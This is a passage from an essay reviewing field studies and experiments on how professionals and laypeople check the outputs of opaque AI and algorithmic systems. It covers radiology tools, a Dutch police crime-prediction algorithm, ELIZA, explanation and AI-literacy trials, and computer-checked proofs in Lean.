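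None of these experiments or polls measured rumour, so its link with opacity is conjecture. The link is plausible because a company that keeps its system secret can't easily disprove a false story about it, and someone who thinks the system is beyond understanding has no reason to look for evidence. A rumour can still lead to checking if it reaches a journalist or regulator who can demand the records.

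## How professionals check systems they cannot see into

Most Americans want a doctor to read their medical scans even if AI reads them more accurately. Having a doctor involved helps only if the doctor checks the AI's result, and doctors can rarely see how the AI reached it. Researchers have spent months or years watching radiologists, bankers and police staff deal with this problem. These field studies record what people did at work, so they are better evidence about scrutiny than most experiments on trust and advice.

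### Three departments in one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) compared three radiology departments at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Their fieldwork began in January 2019 and covered 40 radiologists. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours watching diagnostic work, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews.

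The departments used AI to find lung cancer, breast cancer and to estimate the maturity of children's bones. All three tools used neural networks and had done well in published tests, and none gave reasons for its results. In every department, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. The two differed in most of the cases the researchers watched, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

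| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans in many thin slices, with adjustable contrast and angle | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| What the tool showed | Circles around suspected growths | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the image again and dismissed the tool's result | Looked at the same images again and kept the first opinion |

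Only the lung radiologists regularly questioned the tool's results and used them. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared older scans and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A small white circle that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule, a small growth that can be cancerous. One doctor investigated three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He could judge what was there even though he still didn't know why the tool had marked those spots.

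The breast radiologists had far less time. Each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each case on average, so one extra minute per patient would have added at least an hour and 40 minutes to their day. They also knew from years of use that the tool marked many harmless things, such as old scars. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They rejected individual results with little scrutiny, but they were relying on a kind of informal test of the tool as a whole. That test had a serious weakness, because the radiologists did not get full information about their patients' later health and so could not be sure which marks were false alarms.

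The bone-age radiologists sounded the most mystified by their program. When two of them discussed whether it looked at the wrist bones, one said she didn't know how it worked, and the other sighed, "It's a mystery." They were also baffled that it gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, when their textbook used one-year steps.

Yet they still treated the question as worth pursuing. In one case, a radiologist put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the program put it close to 10. She said she would try to find out why, but she had nothing new to consult, so she went back to the same X-ray and textbook and kept her original opinion. Some of her ignorance was avoidable. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that the program's algorithm could map the areas that had most influenced a result, but the hospital had not installed this feature.

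Since the three tools were about equally opaque, opacity alone cannot explain why only one department investigated its tool's results. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other influences: whether radiologists expect the tool to reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich their other evidence is. The study can't separate these influences because it covered only three departments, which also looked for different diseases. The lung radiologists investigated the tool's marks because they valued it, but they may also have come to value it because investigating showed them that it sometimes caught what they had missed.

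The study offers little evidence that opacity makes professionals defer to a tool. Lebovitz and colleagues say that people who don't question a tool may blindly accept or ignore it, but nearly all their examples from the breast and bone-age departments are of professionals ignoring it. The study doesn't show whether the lung radiologists' extra work produced better diagnoses, because in most cases nobody knew the correct diagnosis.

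The lung radiologists were largely able to engage critically with the tool's recommendations and decide whether to change their own judgement, even though it gave them no explanation. This complicates a common argument for transparency. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it arrives at a recommendation so that they can do these things. An explanation might have saved the radiologists time, but they most needed a detailed scan.

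### Bankers who divide the checking

Anthony (2018), in *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, studied how investment bankers validate the output of their software when they have no physical process or established theory to compare it with. A banker who doubts an estimate of what a company is worth has nothing to look at again, as a radiologist has the patient's body.

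In *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) uses "black boxing" to mean trusting a tool without understanding how it works. Anthony followed four groups in one bank for two years and found that they validated financial analyses in two distinct ways. In one approach, junior and senior bankers divided the checks between them.

Dividing the checks this way can leave the tool itself unexamined. Suppose a program values a company by dividing next year's cash flow by the difference between a discount rate and an assumed growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, the company is worth $10 million ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $200 million. If growth is 2%, it is worth only about $167 million. After careful checks, a junior banker confirms that the cash flow is correct and a senior banker confirms that $200 million is a believable price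 for such a company, but neither asks where the 3% growth rate came from.

The growth rate in this example could go unchecked even if neither banker is in awe of the program. Anyone who opens the program can see the rate, so the opacity comes from how the bank organises the work. Each banker may also assume that the other has looked.

Anthony's earlier work suggests why some people don't examine the technology they use. One essay proposes that status affects whether workers try to understand the assumptions built into a new technology. A junior banker, for instance, might keep quiet for fear of seeming ignorant, and a senior one for fear of seeming out of date. Another essay follows one group over time and finds that when people left, the group changed how it used its technology. If the only person who understands a program leaves, the others have to learn it, replace it or trust it blindly,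 so an organisation can lose the ability to question a tool without anyone deciding to stop questioning it.

### A police algorithm and its interpreters

The Dutch police assigned a separate group of staff to understand an algorithm. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes fieldwork from October 2016 to April 2019, including 565 hours of observation and 33 formal interviews. The published article, *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), reports that these staff eventually replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgements.

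The algorithm, called the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. It used 47 facts about each square, including the average house price and the time since the last burglary. Police data scientists built it with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns such facts into a probability *p*:

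log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

Each *x* is a fact about the square, and each *b* is a weight that the program learned from three years of crime records. The program showed squares with a high enough probability as coloured blocks on a map.

Intelligence officers had to explain this map to local police managers. They had previously worked in the back office, searching databases on request, a job few people thought highly of. The officers asked the data scientists which facts had led the algorithm to highlight a given square, and one officer said even the top three would help. The data scientists gave them the list of variables but said the algorithm did not easily show why it had made a particular prediction. They also claimed that its mathematics "probably extends beyond human reasoning".

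This claim turned a fairly ordinary kind of opacity into a mystery. In a logistic regression, anyone with the weights can multiply each one by the square's value for that variable and see which products raise the score the most. If recent burglaries add 1.5 to the score and house prices add 0.2, the burglaries matter more. A list of these products would have answered much of the officers' question, although it would not have explained why burglars liked the street, and the division of credit between two closely related variables can be arbitrary. Waardenburg accepts that CAS was opaque in practice even to its makers because of the amount of data and the number of predictions, but someone could still look up the 47 products behind a single prediction.

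At first, the officers passed on every prediction because they were afraid to omit one that might come true. Each week they clicked through 168 combinations of time and crime type and typed the results into a long list, which the managers found useless.

The officers then began to investigate, using police records they could already search. They noticed that CAS often predicted that burglaries would happen in the morning. When a family came home to a burgled house, the report gave a period such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the officers worked out that CAS counted the crime at the start of that period. They also found predictions of car burglary in places where cars were not allowed. Like the lung radiologists, they could find likely faults without seeing inside the system.

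When the intelligence officers pointed out faults, the data scientists did not correct them. They replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method" of calculating the times, and that the place without cars really was a parking area. The two groups worked in different buildings and met about twice a year.

The officers started editing the predictions instead. They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time periods to five and from 56 locations to two, and added details such as outdated locks or the names of possible suspects. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. This was a poor test, since police learn little from a prediction that repeats last week's crimes. The officers could have run a much better test by counting how many of the deleted predictions came true. When police patrol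 a predicted location and nothing happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have scared the burglar off. Deleted predictions avoid this problem because they didn't prompt any patrols.

Eventually they stopped relying on CAS. They had an Excel-based tool built that sorted past crime reports and calculated burglary times in a way they could follow. They based their advice on its results and their own judgement, and sometimes checked afterwards whether CAS's predictions matched. The managers never noticed the change. Goffman's remark that the secret behind a mystery is often that there is no mystery fits this case well.

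The managers had several reasons not to ask. They considered CAS extremely complex, and one told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." They wanted short recommendations and looked at their phones during the explanations in meetings. They then usually did what the officers advised. The station had also won a national award after burglaries in its area fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg points out that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving into cybercrime.

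As a result, the intelligence officers gained a regular place in management meetings and a large say in where the police went. Their authority was hardly charismatic, since nobody credited them with extraordinary powers. One manager said he expected people who knew about CAS to have thought their recommendations through. He trusted colleagues whose job was to understand the system, which is a sensible way to run an organisation as long as somebody checks them.

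### Who has the evidence and who takes the blame

In these workplaces, scrutiny depended less on how people felt about a system than on whether they had the means and a reason to question it. Access to the inputs mattered a great deal. The lung radiologists could check particular results against the scan, and the intelligence officers could check them against the crime reports. The police managers saw only a single slide of advice that did not name its source, so they could not have tested it even if they had been paying attention instead of using their phones.

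Access does little good if the people who find errors cannot get anyone to fix them. The intelligence officers' discoveries should have improved CAS for the whole country. But the data scientists dismissed the discoveries, so the officers privately made a replacement, and other police stations could go on using a system with the same faults.

Responsibility can encourage checking, but it can also make people ignore a tool. A lung radiologist at Urbanside said she knew of no colleague who looked less closely because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". A breast radiologist said that if an area worried her, she could not cancel a biopsy just because the tool rated the area as normal. A missed cancer would be her fault, so she would hardly ever drop a suspicion because of the tool's result. Responsibility may explain why radiologists rarely deferred to AI, but not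 why only one of the three departments investigated its results, since radiologists in all three were responsible for their diagnoses.

In court, an opponent has a reason to check for errors. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, describes how Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained made-up quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. She credits the judge with detecting the errors, but a lawyer whose client stood to lose from the ruling had pointed them out to him. Neals later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT for research and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. That review would probably have caught the errors.

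Forming a judgement before seeing the machine's answer helps people notice when they disagree with it, because someone who sees the answer first may never discover that they would have reached a different one. But this order doesn't guarantee scrutiny. All three departments at Urbanside followed it, and two of them mostly dismissed the tool's output. The intelligence officers also ended up deciding first, and then used CAS mainly to support their conclusions.

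Some doctors would rather divide the work than have people and AI judge the same case. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University, who wrote an editorial on the subject with the physician Eric Topol, says that medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, one of their three models would let AI handle some routine cases alone and send the ambiguous or critical ones to radiologists. This would save breast radiologists the time they spend dismissing false alarms. But no radiologist would check the cases AI handled alone, so a hospital would need another way to find its mistakes, such as having doctors reread a random sample.

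### When the advice is wrong

Field studies can rarely show how often professionals accept errors, because nobody knows the right answer at the time. In an experiment, researchers can plant the errors themselves. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate mistakes on three of the six. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output, and they were free to ignore the advice.

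Physicians who received only sound advice earned about 85% of the available marks for their diagnoses and reasoning, while those who received some flawed advice earned about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If that difference came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, the advice lowered their scores by about 28 points on each of those cases.

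This trial is good evidence that wrong advice from a language model can mislead trained professionals, but weaker evidence about whether they checked the advice, since careful checkers also miss errors. The trial was small, and it can't show whether the AI training helped because every physician received it. But these physicians had learned more about language models than most users ever do, and many apparently still followed bad advice, so people don't have to find AI mysterious to do that.

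A 2023 experiment shows that experience gives radiologists considerable but incomplete protection against wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 82% to about 46%.

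These radiologists behaved very differently from the breast radiologists at Urbanside, who dismissed most of their tool's results. One likely reason is that the Urbanside radiologists had already made up their minds before they saw the tool's result. Another is that they had seen its false alarms for years, whereas the participants in the experiment were using an unfamiliar system and had little reason to doubt it.

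### What office workers report

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed a broader group of professionals, 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while people more confident in their own ability reported more.

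All of this is self-reported. People may remember considering an answer carefully when they barely looked at it, or spot errors by habit without thinking of it as critical thinking. The results are also correlations, and the type of task may explain both high confidence and low effort. A person who asks AI to fix the commas in an email has good reason to be confident in it and little reason to think hard.

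Confidence in AI is also different from finding it mysterious. Participants gave more mundane reasons for not thinking critically. Some considered the task unimportant, and others said they lacked time or did not see checking as part of their job.

### Inattention to ordinary machines

People failed to check machines long before AI seemed mysterious. Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators use the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of an automated system that usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

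In a flight-simulation experiment that Parasuraman published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, participants steered an aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught only about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. When they had nothing to do but watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of the faults.

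The participants missed faults because they were busy and the system had behaved consistently, not because the gauges were mysterious. A needle outside its normal range meant a fault, and they could see it. An office worker who has read 50 good summaries from a chatbot and has six more to send before lunch can miss errors in much the same way.

A lack of complacency also helps explain why the Urbanside radiologists did not come to accept their tools' results automatically. Users don't grow complacent about a tool whose results conflict with their own judgment in most cases. Language models could be more dangerous because they are right more often. Rajpurkar, who cofounded a company that makes AI for radiology, cautioned in Radiology Today that the evidence on these biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that more general systems might change how doctors and AI work together. He hopes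 the change will be for the better, but doctors also get less practice catching mistakes when a system rarely makes them.

Incentives can have the same effect as workload. Suppose a clerk earns a bonus for every claim she processes and never hears about the ones she got wrong. Checking the figures only costs her money, whether they came from a neural network or a printed table. Explaining the neural network would not change that, but paying her for each error she finds might.

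Workload, habit and incentives can therefore explain much of the failure to check, even without mystery. They explain less about the Dutch police managers, who had set aside about 20 minutes of their meetings for the intelligence officers' advice and spent some of that time on their phones when they could have asked where a recommendation came from. Their belief that CAS was too complex for them may have been one reason they did not ask, but they also trusted the officers and wanted to get on with police work. The managers kept following the advice after a spreadsheet replaced the algorithm, but nobody had told them about the change, so this does not show which reason mattered most.

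## What explanations, teaching and design do to scrutiny

If the Dutch police managers asked few questions partly because they thought CAS was beyond them, a plain account of how it worked might have helped. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in *ELIZA* (1966) that once someone explains a program in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away" and leaves a collection of procedures, each easy to understand. He expected the observer to think "I could have written that" and to see the program as a curio rather than as "intelligent".

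However, a person who loses respect for a program may stop using it without ever testing one of its answers.

### ELIZA after the explanation

Weizenbaum, who worked at MIT, wanted his readers to reconsider his own program, ELIZA, which is often called the first chatbot. It replied to typed messages roughly as a psychotherapist might. It searched each message for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put some of the pieces into a stock reply. For example, it could find "you" and "me" in "It seems that you hate me" and put the word between them into the reply "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it could reply with a remark that would suit almost any message. The role of therapist helped because a therapist who says "Tell me about boats" seems to have a purpose, while most other people would seem ignorant.

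The Cologne experiments give Weizenbaum's prediction some support, since participants gave a forecast less weight when they learned that the method was a simple average. But explaining ELIZA did not make everyone lose interest in it. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum writes that his secretary, who had long watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt intimate with ELIZA after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked and told them it understood nothing.

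Weizenbaum came to find this disturbing. In 1967 he cited his secretary's request as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book, which Korducki quotes on History.com, he wrote that very short exposure to such a program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he retold the story to interviewers for the rest of his life.

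Weizenbaum's story about his secretary is weaker evidence of delusion than he thought. She may have asked him to leave the room while she used ELIZA because she wanted privacy from her boss. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. ELIZA also offered no facts or advice that she could have checked. Her request suggests that people can go on enjoying a program after they learn how it works, which fits Tully and colleagues' finding that people can want to use AI without thinking highly of its abilities.

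Weizenbaum's account of how the illusion works is more useful. He thought users supplied the missing understanding themselves by assuming that ELIZA had knowledge and reasons behind its replies. An odd reply could even improve their opinion of the program if they thought of a clever reason for it, as some users of the random E-meter did. But he also thought that when their excuses became too numerous or contradicted one another, users might suddenly conclude that the program wasn't so smart after all. If he was right, bad answers can end the illusion as well as an explanation can.

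### Explanations that win agreement

Nobody can describe a large neural network as briefly as Weizenbaum described ELIZA, so most later researchers have tested explanations of single answers, such as why an app recommends a certain meal.

People may accept an explanation just because one is given. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked people at a photocopier for permission to go first. When the request was for five pages, about 60% agreed if they heard no reason, and 93% agreed if they heard "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason. A real reason, being in a rush, worked about as well. When the request was for 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none.

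Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a prototype app that recommended food. Their 30 participants received real explanations, no explanations or "placebic" ones, which conveyed no information. An example of a placebic explanation would be that the app recommends soup because its algorithm selected soup. Placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones. With only 30 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also measured trust, so it can't show whether participants examined the recommendations more or less closely. The photocopier result suggests that people may stop accepting empty reasons when more is at stake.

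In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online and measured their decisions instead of their trust. Participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school entrance exam. An AI recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation. Reviews had the text that most favoured the recommended answer highlighted, while logic questions came with an argument of a sentence or two, based on the book or written by one of the researchers. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews, roughly as often as people working alone. Participants earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which gave them a reason not to copy the AI.

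On the beer reviews, people scored 82% on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. When a standard explanation was added, they scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone in any of the three tasks, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a set of 50 reviews, the AI got 42 right and 8 wrong. If explanations persuaded someone to accept one more right answer and one more wrong one, their score would stay the same.

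Bansal and colleagues suggest this might happen because a highlighted sentence of praise at the start of a review could lead someone to stop reading and miss a negative ending. If so, the explanation reduced scrutiny by drawing attention away from the rest of the review. They did not track what people read, so this remains a guess.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw the standard explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. People working alone judged most of those reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed some obvious errors and become more careful.

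Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with it less in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person what the right answer is.

An explanation can also be wrong about the system it describes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates three questions: whether an explanation is faithful to the model's actual computation, whether people find it plausible, and whether it helps them do something. A fluent explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and Sun warns that it may then give users unjustified confidence. Someone who reads such an explanation no longer notices that the system is as opaque to them as before.

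### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can sometimes reduce overreliance on AI. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking much easier, and do little if it saves no effort.

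They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The easy mazes were 10 squares wide and the hard ones 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path from the start to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Checking the highlighted path for walls takes far less effort than solving a large maze. Other participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which are much harder to check against a picture.

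The results supported the theory. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money people could earn by being right. Vasconcelos et al. think some earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not make the answers much easier to verify. For example, Bansal and colleagues highlighted words in reviews, but a participant who wanted to be sure still had to read the whole review.

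In the earlier example, a 10-minute check was not worth doing for an answer with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot quotes the relevant paragraph and says where it comes from, the check might take only two minutes, which would make it worth doing.

The highlighted path helped because people could compare it with the maze. It didn't show how the AI worked, and there was no AI, because the researchers had prepared the suggestions and paths in advance. So an explanation can make an answer easier to test even if the system behind it remains completely opaque.

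An error in a factual claim is much harder to spot than a wall in a maze. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two documents that the model had used, and then either accepted its verdict or said that the claim needed more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

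| | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Accepted the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

This is one of the few experiments to record scrutiny directly. Explanations reduced it, since many fewer people opened all the documents. But people who saw explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, perhaps with one document, often gave people enough to judge by. The explanations cited particular passages, and some participants said they noticed errors in the model's logic by reading them.

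Opening fewer documents may therefore have been efficient. It could also be a risky habit, because a persuasive explanation might quote its evidence selectively, and someone who hasn't opened the documents would be unlikely to notice. With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest increase in how often people accepted wrong verdicts. Choosing "do more research" is also a fairly weak sign that someone found an error, since a cautious person could choose it every time.

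Where a company puts the evidence may matter more than how it words the explanation. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, nearly two-thirds of all participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies in which a language model's answers came with links to outside sources and only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. The documents in the experiment opened beside the verdict, which took less effort than following a link. But participants were also asked to check facts, so they had more reason to look. In early trials, people became so absorbed in the documents that they paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider its verdicts.

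After opening a document, a reader still has to judge whether it is reliable. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Several took statistics as a good sign, although unreliable documents can contain them too.

### Lessons about AI

Explaining every AI answer separately is laborious, but teaching people how AI works might prepare them to scrutinize any answer. People who know more about AI tend to be less keen to use it, though this correlation doesn't show what effect teaching would have.

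*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which participants made decisions with help from a machine-learning model, some after a tutorial. The tutorials varied in whether they were interactive and whether they covered the specific model participants would use. An interactive tutorial on that model led participants who were good at the task to rely less on the model where they could do better alone. None of the tutorials changed how much weaker participants relied on the model.

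This makes sense if lessons mainly teach people when to prefer their own judgement. Someone whose judgement is poor gains little from knowing that the model may be wrong, because they have no better answer of their own. The people who most need AI's help may therefore benefit least from lessons about its limits. They might instead need a second source, such as the detailed scans the lung radiologists had.

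Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) had more discouraging results with a general lesson, which they report in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave some students in their last year of school a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong, and adopted the wrong suggestions about 52% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

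The students seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. A warning that a system makes mistakes can have this effect if it doesn't specify which answers to doubt. Students could check the suggestions by solving the puzzles themselves, so better lessons might have them practise this instead of reading about neural networks. One short text is also a weak test of what a whole course could do, and the trial with physicians in Pakistan can't measure the effect of a course because all of them took it.

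People also learn about AI from how others describe it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two experiments with short videos about language models. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and a third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Some participants watched no video.

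The first experiment, in November 2024, measured the beliefs of 470 people. The companion video led people to credit language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The machine video did not significantly reduce these beliefs, perhaps because people already rated the models' emotional and bodily capacities close to the minimum. Explaining the mechanism also did not make people like the technology less, though Weizenbaum would presumably have expected it to. Those who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing (5.0 instead of 4.5 out of 7) and more confident about getting them to do what they wanted.

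The second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, tested reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions after reading replies from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply included the claims that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was completely banned. The video made no overall difference to reliance. People in each of the four groups gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time.

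The machine video did slightly reduce agreement with the self-contradictory replies. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% across all groups. They agreed with consistent replies about as often as other people did, so they had not become suspicious of every reply. This is the best sign in either experiment that making AI less mysterious can lead people to read its answers more carefully.

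The gain is modest, about one self-contradictory reply in 20, and agreement is only an indirect measure of careful reading. Half of the self-contradictory replies reached the right answer, so rejecting them did not always help. A more basic limit of looking for contradictions is that a wrong answer can be consistent. Participants did not know the facts, so they agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

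### Making people stop and think

Designers can also change when people see an AI's advice, without teaching them anything about AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think about a decision before accepting advice. In their experiment, 199 participants chose ingredients to substitute in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One version made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their minds. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked.

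Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing people the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses designs based on customer ratings would probably reject the most effective ones.

The benefit of cognitive forcing was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A forced pause gives people time to think, but they may not use it to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who enjoy such thinking less are already more likely to overrely on AI, so cognitive forcing may be least helpful to the people who most need it.

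People who decide first may also defend their answer against advice whether or not it is correct, which would reduce overreliance without any checking. Two of the three departments at Urbanside decided first and still mostly dismissed the AI's results, so people also need a way to find out whether their answer or the AI's is right.

Interfaces can also make a system seem more or less magical. Lupetti and Murray-Rust, who applied Gell's theory to AI products, examined 52 projects by master's students in design. They identified seven design principles and considered how each could add to the enchantment or reduce it. Designers can, for example, hide an AI system's uncertainty and errors or draw attention to them. The analysis gives designers a useful vocabulary, but it is based on the designs and can't show whether a less magical interface leads users to check more.

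Weizenbaum proposed an early interface of this kind. He thought the original ELIZA kept conversations going partly by hiding its misunderstandings, and in 1967 he argued that such programs should reveal them instead. He wrote a new version that could do calculations. When a user asked for the area of a ball with a radius of 10, it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user said no, so it asked about a sphere. When the user agreed, it gave the surface area as about 1,257. Treating the ball as a circle would have given about 314, which could look just as plausible to someone who had forgotten the formula.

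The question about the sphere showed the user the one assumption the answer depended on, when the user could easily correct it, without revealing anything about how the program did arithmetic. A modern chatbot could do something similar by asking which country's tax rules apply before it answers a tax question. Its designers would have to choose these questions well, because people who must confirm 20 assumptions will soon start clicking "yes" without reading them.

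### Proofs that a computer can check

In some fields, people can test an answer thoroughly without knowing anything about its source. Mathematics is the clearest example, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable form.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof in complete detail. The software accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results according to fixed rules. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a neural network or a lucky guess. Even if nobody can explain how a network found its proof, that is no reason to doubt a proof that passes the check.

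Mathematicians still need to check that the formal statement matches the one in the paper, because Lean checks only the statement it receives. If someone defines "prime number" wrongly in the code, Lean may correctly verify a theorem about the wrong numbers. But comparing a page of definitions with a paper is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and it requires no knowledge of the AI. If a proof comes without Lean code, readers have to either write the code themselves or check the proof by hand, where they can easily miss a slip such as a wrong sign.

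Few everyday tasks have a checker like this. Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove and because a proof contains everything needed to verify it. There is no exact definition of a good condolence letter. Medical advice depends on facts about a patient's body, which logic can't supply. A sales forecast can't be checked until after the company has ordered its stock.

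Many tasks do have parts that people can check in a similar way. A programmer can run tests on AI-written code, although the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief, but no database can confirm that the argument is good. These partial checks also help only if someone runs them, and the lawyers with the invented citations did not look up their cases.

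A proof can also be correct without being enlightening. Many mathematicians consider understanding the real goal of their subject, and solving a problem only a proxy for it.

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and whether the idea behind the proof would work elsewhere. They can read every step of the proof, which makes it far less opaque than the network that produced it. But formal proofs are often very long, and checking for mistakes used to be one of the main reasons to work through a difficult argument line by line. Once a computer has done that, mathematicians will read such proofs only out of curiosity, and some may settle for knowing that the theorem is true.
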